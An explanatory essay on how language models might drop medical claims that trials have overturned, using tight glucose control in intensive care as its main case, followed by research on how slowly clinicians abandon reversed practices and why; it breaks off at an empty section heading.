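# Getting AI systems to drop knowledge that has been overturned

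## What counts as overturned knowledge, and what dropping it requires

An overturned claim is a statement that people accepted on good authority and that the same authority, or a better one, later withdrew or contradicted. Medicine produces many of them because doctors often adopt a treatment before anyone has run a large trial of it. Courts also produce them when they overrule a precedent, as do journals when they retract a paper. Books and articles containing the old claim usually remain in circulation after the correction, and language models learn from them along with newer texts.

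An answer is stale when it repeats the overturned claim. Other wrong answers, such as a drug dose nobody ever recommended, are a different kind of error, and a repair aimed at the old claim will not fix them. Developers can try to correct a stale answer by giving the model a current document with each question, by directly editing the numbers that store what the model has learned, or by training it further. Whether any of these methods has worked depends on what kind of claim was overturned and what "dropping" it should mean.

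### Four ways for a claim to go out of date

In a reversal, the claim was never right. Doctors used to give the drugs encainide and flecainide after a heart attack to suppress extra heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death, until a randomized trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, use these drugs as their example of a reversal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, define a medical reversal as a practice that randomized trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. They reviewed 3,017 randomized trials, identified 415 that tested an established practice and found against it, and excluded 19 of those because systematic reviews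 refuted their findings. That left 396 reversals, or 13% of the trials.

Doctors also switch treatments in cases of replacement, where the old treatment still works. Niven and colleagues give the example of tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that replaced the older alteplase for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The only claim about alteplase that no longer holds is that it was the best drug of its kind, so a model that now calls it useless has overcorrected.

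Knowledge can expire without anyone having made a mistake. The 2021 edition of the international guideline on sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, was current until the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) published its successor. A model whose output still describes the 2021 edition as current is repeating a claim that was correct when its training text was written.

A retraction removes the support for a claim but leaves the question open. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid-19 patients. Three of the paper's four authors retracted it in June because Surgisphere, the company that held the records, would not release them for an independent audit. The retraction returned readers to what they knew before the paper appeared, without showing that the drug was safe.

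Logicians who study belief change use different operations for these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the standard framework, in which an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences that includes everything they imply. Contraction by a sentence p yields a subset of K that doesn't contain p. Revision by p adds p and removes other sentences to keep the result consistent. A retraction calls for contraction, and a reversal for revision. Expiry calls for a third operation, which Katsuno and Mendelzon named update (*Dynamics of Beliefs* summarizes their work). In an update, the agent changes its beliefs because the world has changed, whereas in a revision it has only received better evidence about the world. The difference affects answers to questions about the past. After an update, "Was the 2021 sepsis guideline current in 2023?" should still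 get a yes. "Did encainide protect heart-attack patients in 1985?" should get a no after a revision, although most cardiologists might have said yes at the time.

A claim that merely lacks good evidence falls outside all four. In *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) distinguish contradicted practices from unproven ones and point out that the unproven ones are far more common. One evaluation they cite found that the existing evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the interventions in a large database of medical reviews. A model that recommends one of those interventions may deserve criticism, but its answer is not stale, because no current claim contradicts it.

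### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

The reversal on intensive insulin therapy is documented in enough detail to test almost any remedy against it. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even those without diabetes. Patients with very high readings die more often, but that doesn't show that lowering their blood sugar with insulin helps them. Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues (2001) tested whether it does in a trial in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, reported in *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*. Deaths during intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The gain came from patients who stayed more than five days, among whom mortality fell from 20.2% to 10.6%.

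Guideline writers took this up quickly. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a review of two decades of sepsis care, traces the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2004 advice to keep glucose below 150 mg/dL mainly to the Leuven trial. The Leuven group's second trial, in a medical unit in 2006, found no survival benefit. Many professional organizations were still recommending tight control in 2009, when *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues) reported the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, whose results went against tight control.

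| | Leuven (2001) | NICE-SUGAR (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548, one surgical unit, all on ventilators | 6,104, medical and surgical, 42 hospitals |
| Tight target | 80–110 mg/dL | 81–108 mg/dL |
| Comparison target | 180–200 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less |
| Deaths counted | During intensive care | Within 90 days |
| Deaths under tight control | 4.6% | 27.5% |
| Deaths in the comparison group | 8.0% | 24.9% |

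In NICE-SUGAR, there was one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. The odds ratio for death was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.28, so the results were compatible with anything from a very small harm to a considerable one. Severe hypoglycemia, a glucose level of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control patients and 0.5% of the others.

The two trials differed in their comparison patients' blood sugar. The Leuven doctors kept it at 180 to 200 mg/dL, whereas in NICE-SUGAR it averaged 144, against 115 in the tight group. Most NICE-SUGAR patients were also fed through the gut, while Finfer and colleagues note that many patients in the earlier trials were fed mainly into a vein. They could not rule out that tight control helps some patients, or say whether the harm came from the lower blood sugar, the insulin or something else. They still advised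 against the lower target for critically ill adults.

Later evidence supports that advice but weakens the claim of harm. Honarmand, Sirimaturos and colleagues (2024), in *Society of Critical Care Medicine Guidelines on Glycemic Control*, pooled the randomized trials and found no effect of tight control on mortality in mixed groups of patients. Severe hypoglycemia was more common with tight control, but infections were fewer and stays in intensive care were shorter. They suggest against aiming for 80 to 139 mg/dL and prefer 140 to 200. The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) recommends starting insulin at a threshold of 180 mg/dL and then aiming for 140 to 180 for most patients in intensive care. The association's 2026 edition keeps the threshold, according to the overview in NEJM Clinician, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 edition uses the same one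 for sepsis. Intensive care units changed more slowly than the guidelines.

Tight glucose control might well not count as a reversal under a strict definition, because guideline writers replaced one range with another. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, for example, counts a reversal only where a later edition advises against a practice and puts nothing in its place, and it lists just 11 across 129 guidelines. But the old glucose range was never the better choice for patients in general, so the change is a reversal in the sense that matters for a model's answers.

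Writing the claims out in full helps. The overturned claim is that adults in intensive care should have their glucose held at 80 to 110 mg/dL because this lowers their risk of death. The current claim is that doctors should start insulin at about 180 mg/dL and, for most patients, aim for 140 to 180. An answer of 140 to 200 is also current, based on Honarmand and colleagues. The statement "The Leuven trial found fewer deaths under tight control" is not part of either claim. It accurately reports a 2001 result, and nobody has withdrawn it.

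### Where a language model holds such a claim

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it computes. During training, a computer has the model predict each next word in a passage from the words before it, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over far more text than any person could read. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can then answer from the weights alone.

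Training on a 2003 review article that praised the Leuven protocol and on a 2012 guideline that warned against it adjusted the same weights, and the model's answer reflects the combined effect. Unlike the set of separate sentences that logicians work with, the weights contain no dated entry for "glucose target, intensive care" that an engineer could find and delete.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training text. The cutoff explains only some outdated answers, though people tend to blame it for all of them. A model whose text ends in mid-2025 cannot have learned of the 2026 sepsis guideline, so the cutoff may explain an outdated answer about sepsis. It doesn't explain one about tight glucose control, because the same model has had sixteen years of writing about NICE-SUGAR to learn from. A later cutoff fixes expiry fairly reliably, but there is less reason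 to expect it to fix a reversal, where the correction was already in the training text.

A model can also answer from a document instead of from its weights. In retrieval, software searches a collection of texts when a question comes in and places what it finds in the model's input, ahead of the question. A hospital could supply the American Diabetes Association's chapter this way, and the model could read the range of 140 to 180 from it. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so if the search fails or someone switches it off, the model falls back on its parametric knowledge. If the model learned 80 to 110 in training but the chapter gives 140 to 180, there is a context-memory conflict, and the model may answer with either range.

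### Five requirements for dropping a claim

A model that has dropped the tight-control claim should, at a minimum, no longer assert it. When asked for the glucose target of an adult in intensive care, it should not answer 80 to 110 mg/dL, or 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L, the same range in the units used by British and Australian hospitals. This should hold however the question is phrased. If a user asks, "Since tight control lowers mortality, how often should nurses measure glucose?", the model should correct the premise even if it also gives a measuring schedule.

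The model must also stop acting on the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a nurse might ask for a draft insulin protocol, or a doctor might paste in a patient's chart and ask what the team has overlooked. If the chart shows a reading of 125 mg/dL and the model proposes starting insulin, it is still following the Leuven target, even if it can recite the results of NICE-SUGAR. Honarmand and colleagues report that the Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2012 guideline advised starting insulin at 150. A proposal to start at 160 would therefore also be outdated, but it is harder to classify because it matches this later, milder advice, so testers need to know which old version they are looking for.

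The model also has to give the current claim, because it could meet both of these demands by refusing to answer, which wouldn't help anyone treating a patient. Here the current claim is that treatment should start at a blood sugar of about 180 mg/dL and aim for 140 to 180 in most patients. A model that learns "tight control is dangerous" and concludes that doctors should leave high blood sugar alone has overcorrected, and its new answer is also wrong. The form of the current claim depends on the kind of overturning. After a retraction, it may be only that the evidence for the old claim is gone and the question is open.

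A fourth requirement, in tension with the others, is that the model should still be able to answer questions about what people once believed, and when. A lawyer reviewing a death in 2005 needs to know that a doctor who gave insulin at 130 mg/dL was following advice that many professional bodies then endorsed. A medical student needs the same background to understand an article from 2004. A method that erased the whole subject, including the Leuven trial, would therefore go too far for the hospital. Nor can anyone test for success by searching the model's answers for "80 to 110", because a good answer about the history of intensive care will contain those numbers, attached to a date.

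Finally, the change must leave the model's other knowledge intact. Damage could occur anywhere, but it is most likely among facts that share the overturned claim's words and have nearly the same numbers. For example, the American Diabetes Association recommends a glucose range of 100 to 180 mg/dL outside intensive care. It accepts 110 to 140 for selected patients, such as some who are critically ill and undergoing cardiac surgery, provided their glucose does not drop too low, and it tolerates readings up to 250 in some terminally ill people. Authorities do not fully agree on cardiac surgery, since Honarmand and colleagues would manage those patients like everyone else in the intensive care unit. A model that has properly dropped the Leuven target can still report that disagreement, and it does not flag a surgeon's target of 120 as an error.

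## How quickly clinicians abandon practices that trials have overturned

After a trial overturns a practice, some doctors stop within months and others continue for decades. A hospital that wants to compare a model's outdated answers with its own staff's habits needs to know how quickly clinicians change, but researchers have counted reversals more thoroughly than they have measured how quickly practice changes afterwards.

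### How often trials overturn an established practice

For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, and found 1,344 that concerned a medical practice. They classified each by whether the practice was new or already in use, and by how well it performed. They called a new practice a "replacement" if it beat the standard of care and "back to the drawing board" if it did no better. They called an existing practice a "reaffirmation" if it beat a lesser therapy and a "reversal" if it did no better.

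More than half of the articles (756) were replacements. Only 363 tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

The 40% can't be applied to medical practice as a whole, because researchers choose which established practices to test and presumably favor the ones they doubt. Bolder (2019) points out in *Identifying Medical Reversals* that a leading journal may also prefer surprising results, but still multiplies the 40% by the half of medical practices whose effectiveness is unknown, and estimates that 20% of current practice will be reversed. This calculation assumes, with little support, that untested practices would fail as often as those researchers chose to test, and that the other half of medicine is safe from reversal.

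Herrera-Perez and colleagues found their 396 reversals in randomized trials published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. The later start for the *New England Journal* avoided overlap with the earlier review. They counted a practice as established if guidelines included it or if they could show that doctors used it outside research, even intermittently. Their figures imply that about 1,640 trials tested an established practice and that 24% of these produced a reversal, well below the earlier 40%. The two reviews covered different journals and different kinds of article, so the lower rate is not evidence that medicine improved.

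Systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the other 78. The 209 confirmed reversals are a good starting point for anyone collecting overturned claims to test a model.

### Separating a trial's effect from a decline already under way

The usual tool for timing abandonment is the interrupted time series. Researchers take the share of patients who receive a treatment in each month or quarter, usually from insurance claims or hospital records. They fit one straight line to the period before the trial's publication and another to the period after it. In its simplest form the model is:

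y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Here y(t) is the share of patients treated in month t, and T is the month of publication. D(t) is 0 before publication and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the slope before publication, c is the sudden change in level at publication, and d is the change in slope.

Suppose that use of a drug fell steadily from 42% of patients to 30% in the two years before a trial was published, or half a point a month, and stood at 18% a year after publication. If the earlier trend had continued, use would have reached 24% by then, so only 6 points of the fall can be attributed to the trial. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 12. If use dropped to 27% at publication and then fell by 0.75 points a month, the sudden drop (c) is −3 points and the change in slope (d) is −0.25 points a month, which accounts for the other 3 points over the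 year.

This subtraction works only if the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and often it would not have. Use cannot fall below zero, so most declines eventually flatten out, and the extended line may then hide a real response to the trial. The method also can't separate the trial's effect from the effects of other events at about the same time, such as a regulator's warning or a change in what insurers pay. A comparison group would help, but it is hard to find doctors who haven't heard of a famous trial.

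Practices also decline when no trial has overturned them. *Routine Immediate Postoperative Chest Radiography After Minimally Invasive Pulmonary Lobectomy* (2026) followed 554 patients who had part of a lung removed. The average number of chest X-rays per patient fell from 4.81 in 2016 to 3.31 in 2025. Because the decline was fairly steady, a researcher who compared the years before and after any date in the middle of that decade would find an apparent effect.

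### Blood sugar after NICE-SUGAR

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, applied the method to 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They counted patients as under tight control if their most extreme glucose reading on the first day was between 80 and 110 mg/dL. Before the Leuven trial appeared, 17.2% of patients met that definition. The share then grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter. At that rate, it would have reached 26% to 28% by the time NICE-SUGAR appeared about seven years later.

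After NICE-SUGAR, the share of patients under tight control did not change, and neither did the share with glucose readings of 180 or more. Hypoglycemia, which the study defined as a reading below 70, immediately fell by a relative 22.4% (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 30.1%), with no further change. One plausible explanation is that staff became more careful about the lowest values without giving up the target.

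The measure is blunt because it records patients' blood sugar, not what their doctors were aiming for. Some patients have readings of 80 to 110 without any insulin, which is presumably why 17.2% of patients met the definition before there was a trial to follow. If doctors had completely abandoned the practice, the share would therefore have returned to about 17%, not zero. The records show no decline starting after NICE-SUGAR was published, but they stop at the end of 2012, less than four years later, so they cannot rule out a later one.

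Australia and New Zealand also saw little change after NICE-SUGAR, but for a different reason. According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, intensive care units there had never adopted intensive insulin therapy, despite the recommendations of the time. Their patients' glucose was already in the range of the trial's comparison group. Control loosened slightly after the trial, and more so in the units that had taken part. Little change after a negative trial can thus mean either that clinicians ignored the result or that they weren't using the practice in the first place, and only data on its use before the trial can distinguish the two.

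### Anemia drugs after the TREAT trial

Chronic kidney disease often causes anemia, which doctors treat with drugs that stimulate the bone marrow to make red blood cells. The two main ones in the United States are epoetin and the longer-acting darbepoetin. A large trial called TREAT, published in October 2009, compared using darbepoetin to reach a hemoglobin level of 13 g/dL with giving it only when hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. The higher target did not reduce deaths, heart problems or kidney failure, and it raised the risk of stroke. In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its warning on both drugs, advising doctors to use the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions.

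Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, used insurance claims to track the use of both drugs among patients with moderate to severe kidney disease who were not on dialysis. The claims ran from 2007 to 2013 for patients in traditional Medicare (the public program for older Americans), and from 2007 to 2015 for patients with commercial insurance or Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Vu and colleagues excluded the three months before and after both the trial and the warning, so that anticipation and brief reactions would not affect the results.

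Use of epoetin and darbepoetin was already falling when TREAT was published. Among patients with commercial insurance, epoetin use fell from 16% in January 2007 to 10% in September 2009, and darbepoetin use fell from 12% to 8%. Earlier trials, in 1998 and 2006, had already raised concerns about high hemoglobin targets. The table adds up the estimated changes to give the slope in each period. Slopes are in percentage points a month and jumps are in percentage points. "Unclear" marks a jump that could easily be due to chance.

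| Drug and insurance | Slope before TREAT | Slope after TREAT | Slope after FDA warning | Jump after TREAT | Jump after FDA warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darbepoetin, commercial | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.05 | Unclear | −1.33 |
| Darbepoetin, Medicare Advantage | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.03 | Unclear | −0.66 |
| Darbepoetin, traditional Medicare | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.61 | −0.60 |
| Epoetin, commercial | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.06 | Unclear | Unclear |
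| Epoetin, Medicare Advantage | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.06 | Unclear | −0.87 |
| Epoetin, traditional Medicare | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.32 | −0.18 |

TREAT tested darbepoetin, but only epoetin use fell faster after the trial. Darbepoetin use kept falling no faster than before, and dropped clearly only after the FDA acted. Doctors may have applied the trial's findings to both drugs, or the change may have come from health authorities and insurers, which were also changing guidelines and payment rules in response to the risks. Among commercially insured patients, the faster decline lowered epoetin use by about 2 extra percentage points in a year, from a starting level of 10%, though most of the overall fall had begun before TREAT.

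Insurance claims also omit the high hemoglobin target, which is the part of the practice that the trial overturned. A doctor who still prescribes a low dose to a patient with a hemoglobin of 9 is following the FDA's advice, so use of the drug would not fall to zero even if every doctor abandoned the high target.

Kidney specialists, who prescribe these drugs most, generally responded more than primary care doctors did. The exception was traditional Medicare, where specialists' use of darbepoetin rose more than primary care doctors' just after the trial.

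### Hormone therapy and a monitor in the operating room

Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known case of clinicians quickly abandoning a practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list it among their reversals because the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large American trials, found that its mix of risks and benefits made it unsuitable for preventing chronic disease. American prescriptions fell steeply within a year of the first results in 2002. The overall fall is hard to interpret because women also take hormones to relieve hot flushes, a use the reversal did not concern. Some of the fall may have come from women giving up a treatment that was helping them.

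Anesthetists have been much slower to abandon the bispectral index (BIS) monitor, which turns a patient's brain waves into a number from 0 to 100. During surgery they aim for 40 to 60 to make sure that the patient is not awake. A 2004 trial with 2,463 patients, funded by its maker, found that the monitor cut the risk of awareness by 82%. By July 2007 about half of American operating rooms had one. Two further trials, in 2008 with about 2,000 patients and in 2011 with about 6,000, compared it with monitoring the concentration of anesthetic gas, and neither found it better at preventing awareness. Bolder cites hospital data showing that staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston still used it in about 53% of operations between January 2013 and October 2014.

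That figure shows that the practice persisted, but not how quickly clinicians abandoned it. It comes from one hospital at one time, and the share of operating rooms that owned a monitor in 2007 can't be compared directly with the share of patients monitored with it in 2013. The device also wasn't harmful in these trials, and Bolder notes evidence that patients wake two or three minutes sooner with it. Anesthetists therefore had less reason to stop using it than doctors had to stop keeping blood sugar too low.

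### Tests and treatments in children's hospitals

The most recent figures come from pediatrics and cover low-value care, a broader category than reversal. It includes tests and drugs that some patients need but that professional societies advise against using routinely.

Joseph, in *Implementation has a playbook. De-implementation has a prayer*, describes a recent *Pediatrics* study of chest X-rays for children with asthma attacks. It covered more than 650,000 emergency visits to 38 American children's hospitals from 2016 to 2024. Professional societies had advised against routine X-rays for over two decades, and the images change treatment in fewer than 5% of cases. Even so, 22% of the children had one, with a range of 13% to 37% across hospitals. The overall rate fell sharply when the pandemic began in early 2020, but it then returned almost to its old level and did not decline meaningfully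 over the eight years.

In an older national survey, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, the odds that a child with moderate to severe asthma would get an X-ray in an American emergency department rose by about 6% a year between 1995 and 2009. The flat rate in children's hospitals may therefore be an improvement on that trend, although the two studies covered different hospitals.

The rebound after 2020 matters because most studies of abandonment stop once use has fallen. Niven and colleagues' scoping review covered 109 articles on the subject, only two of which discussed how to keep an abandoned practice from coming back.

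The problem extends beyond asthma X-rays. In *Trends in Low-Value Care Among Children's Hospitals*, House, Marin and Coon (2024) tracked 30 services and found that relatively few measures of low-value care improved between 2016 and 2022. Treatments did better than diagnostic tests. The largest fall was from 60% to 48%, and the largest rise was from 23% to 38%.

Estimates of how quickly clinicians abandoned overturned practices for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, depend heavily on where researchers look. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised against several common tests and drugs for it in a 2006 guideline and again in a 2014 update. *Trends Over Time in Use of Nonrecommended Tests and Treatments* followed a sample of children's hospitals for 13 years and found that use of most of these declined steadily. After the update, use of bronchodilators, drugs that open the airways,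 fell more than twice as fast as before.

Joseph reports, however, that at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, one of the country's leading children's hospitals, use of the bronchodilator albuterol dipped after the 2014 update but returned to its old level within weeks. X-ray use also persisted in general emergency departments. Burstein and colleagues, whose study Physician's Weekly summarizes, examined a national sample of 612 children with bronchiolitis from 2007 to 2015, most of them seen outside teaching and children's hospitals. Doctors X-rayed 46.1% of the children in the sample, and the share did not change from year to year.

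### The 17-year figure

People who write about slow change in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Lawday, Mattick and Bethune (2024), in *Does randomised evidence alter clinical practise?*, cite this figure as the average time from a trial's publication to widespread adoption of evidence-based practice. The figure therefore measures how long doctors take to start doing something new.

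A 2015 trial called STITCH found that patients had fewer hernias a year after abdominal surgery if the surgeon closed the wound with small stitches. In 2019 Lawday and colleagues interviewed nine surgeons at one English hospital about this new technique. Three used it routinely, three occasionally and three not at all. Surgeons who adopt it are replacing an older technique with a newer one. But after a reversal, as Bolder notes, the better alternative is often an earlier treatment or no treatment, so the incentives and the psychological barriers differ.

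Another weakness of the 17-year average is that it leaves out practices that clinicians never adopted, since those have no delay from publication to adoption to measure. Lawday and colleagues also cite estimates that only half of evidence-based medicine ever enters general practice.

A comparable average for abandonment would need an agreed starting date, which often doesn't exist. For the anemia drugs, the starting date could be 1998 (the first warning sign), 2006 or 2009 (the later trials), or 2011 (the FDA's revision). Choosing the latest date makes doctors look quick to stop, but it leaves out the years in which they kept prescribing the drugs despite the early evidence.

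### Why some practices go faster than others

The measured speed of change varies widely, even within the same hospitals responding to the same trial. Hypoglycemia fell by a relative 22% as soon as NICE-SUGAR appeared, but there was no detectable move away from tight glucose control in nearly four years. The slowest case is X-rays for asthma, at more than two decades counting from the first advice against them. These cases are too varied and too few for a typical delay to mean much.

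The contrast within the blood-sugar data may reflect which harms staff could see. A nurse sees a dangerously low reading at once and can connect it to the insulin, but the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR showed up only when researchers compared thousands of patients. Staff could therefore correct the low readings without accepting that the target was wrong.

Who delivers the message probably matters as well. Darbepoetin use dropped in all three insurance groups after the FDA revised its warning, whereas no such drop had followed TREAT alone. The revision came 20 months after the trial, though, and may have worked partly because doctors already knew the evidence. The children's hospital data suggest that clinicians give up drugs more readily than tests, perhaps because an unnecessary X-ray rarely does visible harm.

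These explanations rest on comparisons between a few practices that differed in many ways, and the studies did not measure abandonment on a common scale. Vu and colleagues counted prescriptions; Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues counted glucose readings; and the Boston figure is a count of operations. Some of the apparent difference in speed could come from the different measures, since a doctor can change a dose or a target long before the change shows up in a count of patients treated.

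## Why clinicians keep reversed practices, and what makes them stop

A doctor can read a trial, accept its result and still continue the practice it overturned. Some of the causes lie in how people reason, remember and form habits. Others are the fees insurers pay, order forms, colleagues and patients, which stay the same even when better information changes the doctor's mind.

### Reasoning from information known to be false

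People often keep drawing conclusions from a statement after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert had 61 students read thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire. Some read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet containing oil paint and gas cylinders. Part of this group later read a correction stating that the closet had contained neither. All the students then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions.

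Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, compared with 3.88 among students who read no correction. That difference could easily be due to chance. Yet 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction. Other students read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and they averaged 1.13 such answers, so having the materials in mind was not enough to produce the effect. Students relied on the paint and gas when these could explain the fire, and the correction removed that explanation without offering another.

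In a second experiment with 81 students, some of those who read the correction also read about gasoline-soaked rags at the scene, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of responses per student.

| What the students read | Inferences based on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
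| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. Reading about signs of arson brought the number of inferences close to that of students who had never read about the paint and gas, but it did little to reduce direct mentions of the paint and gas.

The effect is probably smaller than these early experiments suggest. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated a 1994 version of the experiment online with 44 French-speaking adults, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Participants who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the report, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read it. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval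 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the 1.52 of the original. An earlier attempt by other researchers found no difference, but their comparison group had also read about the paint and gas.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected, with a correlation of about 0.05, only just distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, and when the correction was delayed. Tight glucose control met all three conditions because the claim came from a randomized trial, guidelines repeated it, and the correction, NICE-SUGAR, appeared eight years later.

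Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work, partly because they define success differently. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false scientific claims and found an average effect close to zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined the fall in belief after a correction, counted as positive, with the false belief that remained, counted as negative. If a false claim raises belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20, the 20-point fall and the 20 points that remain cancel out, and the correction seems to have done nothing.

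Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, analyzed separately how much corrections lowered belief and how much belief remained. Belief fell by 0.48 standard deviations and 0.39 remained, but Simmons advises against citing either figure because the studies are too different to average. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the fall at 0.39 and defend combining the two measures into one score, arguing that debunking a claim means more than reducing belief in it. Neither side disputes that corrections lower belief or that some belief usually remains.

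The problem may begin when people first take in a claim. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read a news report in which one source made a statement and another withdrew it. Telling readers how credible a source was affected their later judgments only if they learned this before reading what the source said, even though those who learned it afterwards still knew it before they answered the questions. This fits the theory that readers build a picture of events as they read and revise it incompletely. It counts against the theory that they only fail to recall the correction later, although some of the results fitted neither theory.

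These findings come from people who read invented stories, so they apply to doctors only by analogy. The effect also varies with the kind of belief. In *Did he or didn't he?*, retracted information about a person's bad behavior kept influencing readers' impressions in only one of three experiments. The reasoning behind a treatment is more like beliefs about the warehouse fire, because it explains why patients get better or worse.

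### Theory and habit

Clinicians can keep a failing practice when a plausible theory lets them explain away its failures. Montini and Graham (2015), in *Entrenched practices and other biases*, describe this in the history of radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer that removed the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes under the arm. Its inventor, Halsted, believed the cancer started in one place and spread outward, so a wide enough cut should stop it. Surgeons blamed recurrences on operating too late or removing too little, so no death could count as evidence against the theory.

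In 1941, the Scottish surgeon McWhirter began treating breast cancer patients with radiation and a smaller operation than the radical mastectomy. In the United States, the number of radical mastectomies kept rising every year until 1968. Only one of the clinical reports and trials published by 1990 that compared radical mastectomy with lesser operations favored the radical one.

Doctors can continue a practice out of habit even after they have rejected the theory behind it. In *How the dual process model of human cognition can inform efforts...* (2018), a paper on ending harmful or ineffective care, Helfrich, Rose and colleagues distinguish reflective from automatic thinking. Reflective thinking is slow and deliberate, and doctors need it to weigh a new trial. Automatic thinking is a fast, largely unconscious response to a cue, learned through practice.

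In one example, a doctor sees a breathless patient with mild to moderate chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and prescribes an inhaled steroid, as they would for asthma. In most such patients the drug does little good and may increase the risk of pneumonia. The doctor doesn't know the current guideline, but knowing it might not be enough, because people who are tired, busy or interrupted quickly forget what they meant to do differently.

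Davidson, Ye and Mensah (2017), in *De-implementation Science*, add that stopping a habit does not erase it. According to the conditioning research they cite, a person learns a new response tied to particular circumstances, and the old one can return in others. A doctor may read about the overuse of antibiotics at lunch and still prescribe one unnecessarily that afternoon, with the patient in the room. They therefore suggest putting reminders where doctors make the decision, such as on a poster in the doctor's office. Both papers are theoretical and report no new data.

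### Fifteen physicians on giving up a practice

For *The physician's experience of changing clinical practice* (2017), Gupta, Boland and Aron interviewed 15 primary care physicians at the Veterans Affairs medical center in Cleveland and its clinics about practices they had tried to abandon. The physicians found it easier to add a practice than to stop one. One said colleagues would start prescribing a promising new drug right away, but getting people to stop something was "almost close to impossible".

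Experiences with individual patients strongly influenced the clinicians. One physician had followed the advice against routine PSA tests, a blood test for prostate cancer, with a patient who later died of the disease. She then began adding the test to other patients' blood work, and said she would rather live with complications from biopsies than have someone die because she hadn't checked. Another kept prescribing hormone therapy to women who refused to stop taking it. She accepted that heavy use had probably caused harm across the population, but doubted that it had caused breast cancer in any of her own patients.

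A doctor's own patients are usually too few to confirm or refute the result of a large trial. At the death rates in NICE-SUGAR, a doctor who treated 100 patients under each glucose target would expect 27 or 28 deaths with tight control and 25 without. About three times in ten, the doctor would see fewer deaths with tight control just by chance.

Colleagues and patients also kept old practices going. One physician had stopped ordering routine liver tests for healthy patients on cholesterol-lowering statins, but a nurse at the clinic ordered them anyway before appointments. Another physician explained the harms of breast cancer screening to her patients, but most still wanted a mammogram.

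All 15 physicians were willing to make exceptions to guidelines. Some exceptions are consistent with the new advice, such as testing a patient with liver disease when the guideline on liver tests covers only people with healthy livers. Others, such as adding PSA tests for patients who don't need them, bring the old practice back. Gupta and colleagues conclude that physicians very rarely unlearn a practice completely and tend to develop personal rules about when to return to it. Their sample was small and not random, since most of the physicians joined on a colleague's recommendation, so it can't show how common any of these reasons is.

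### Fees, specialties and patients

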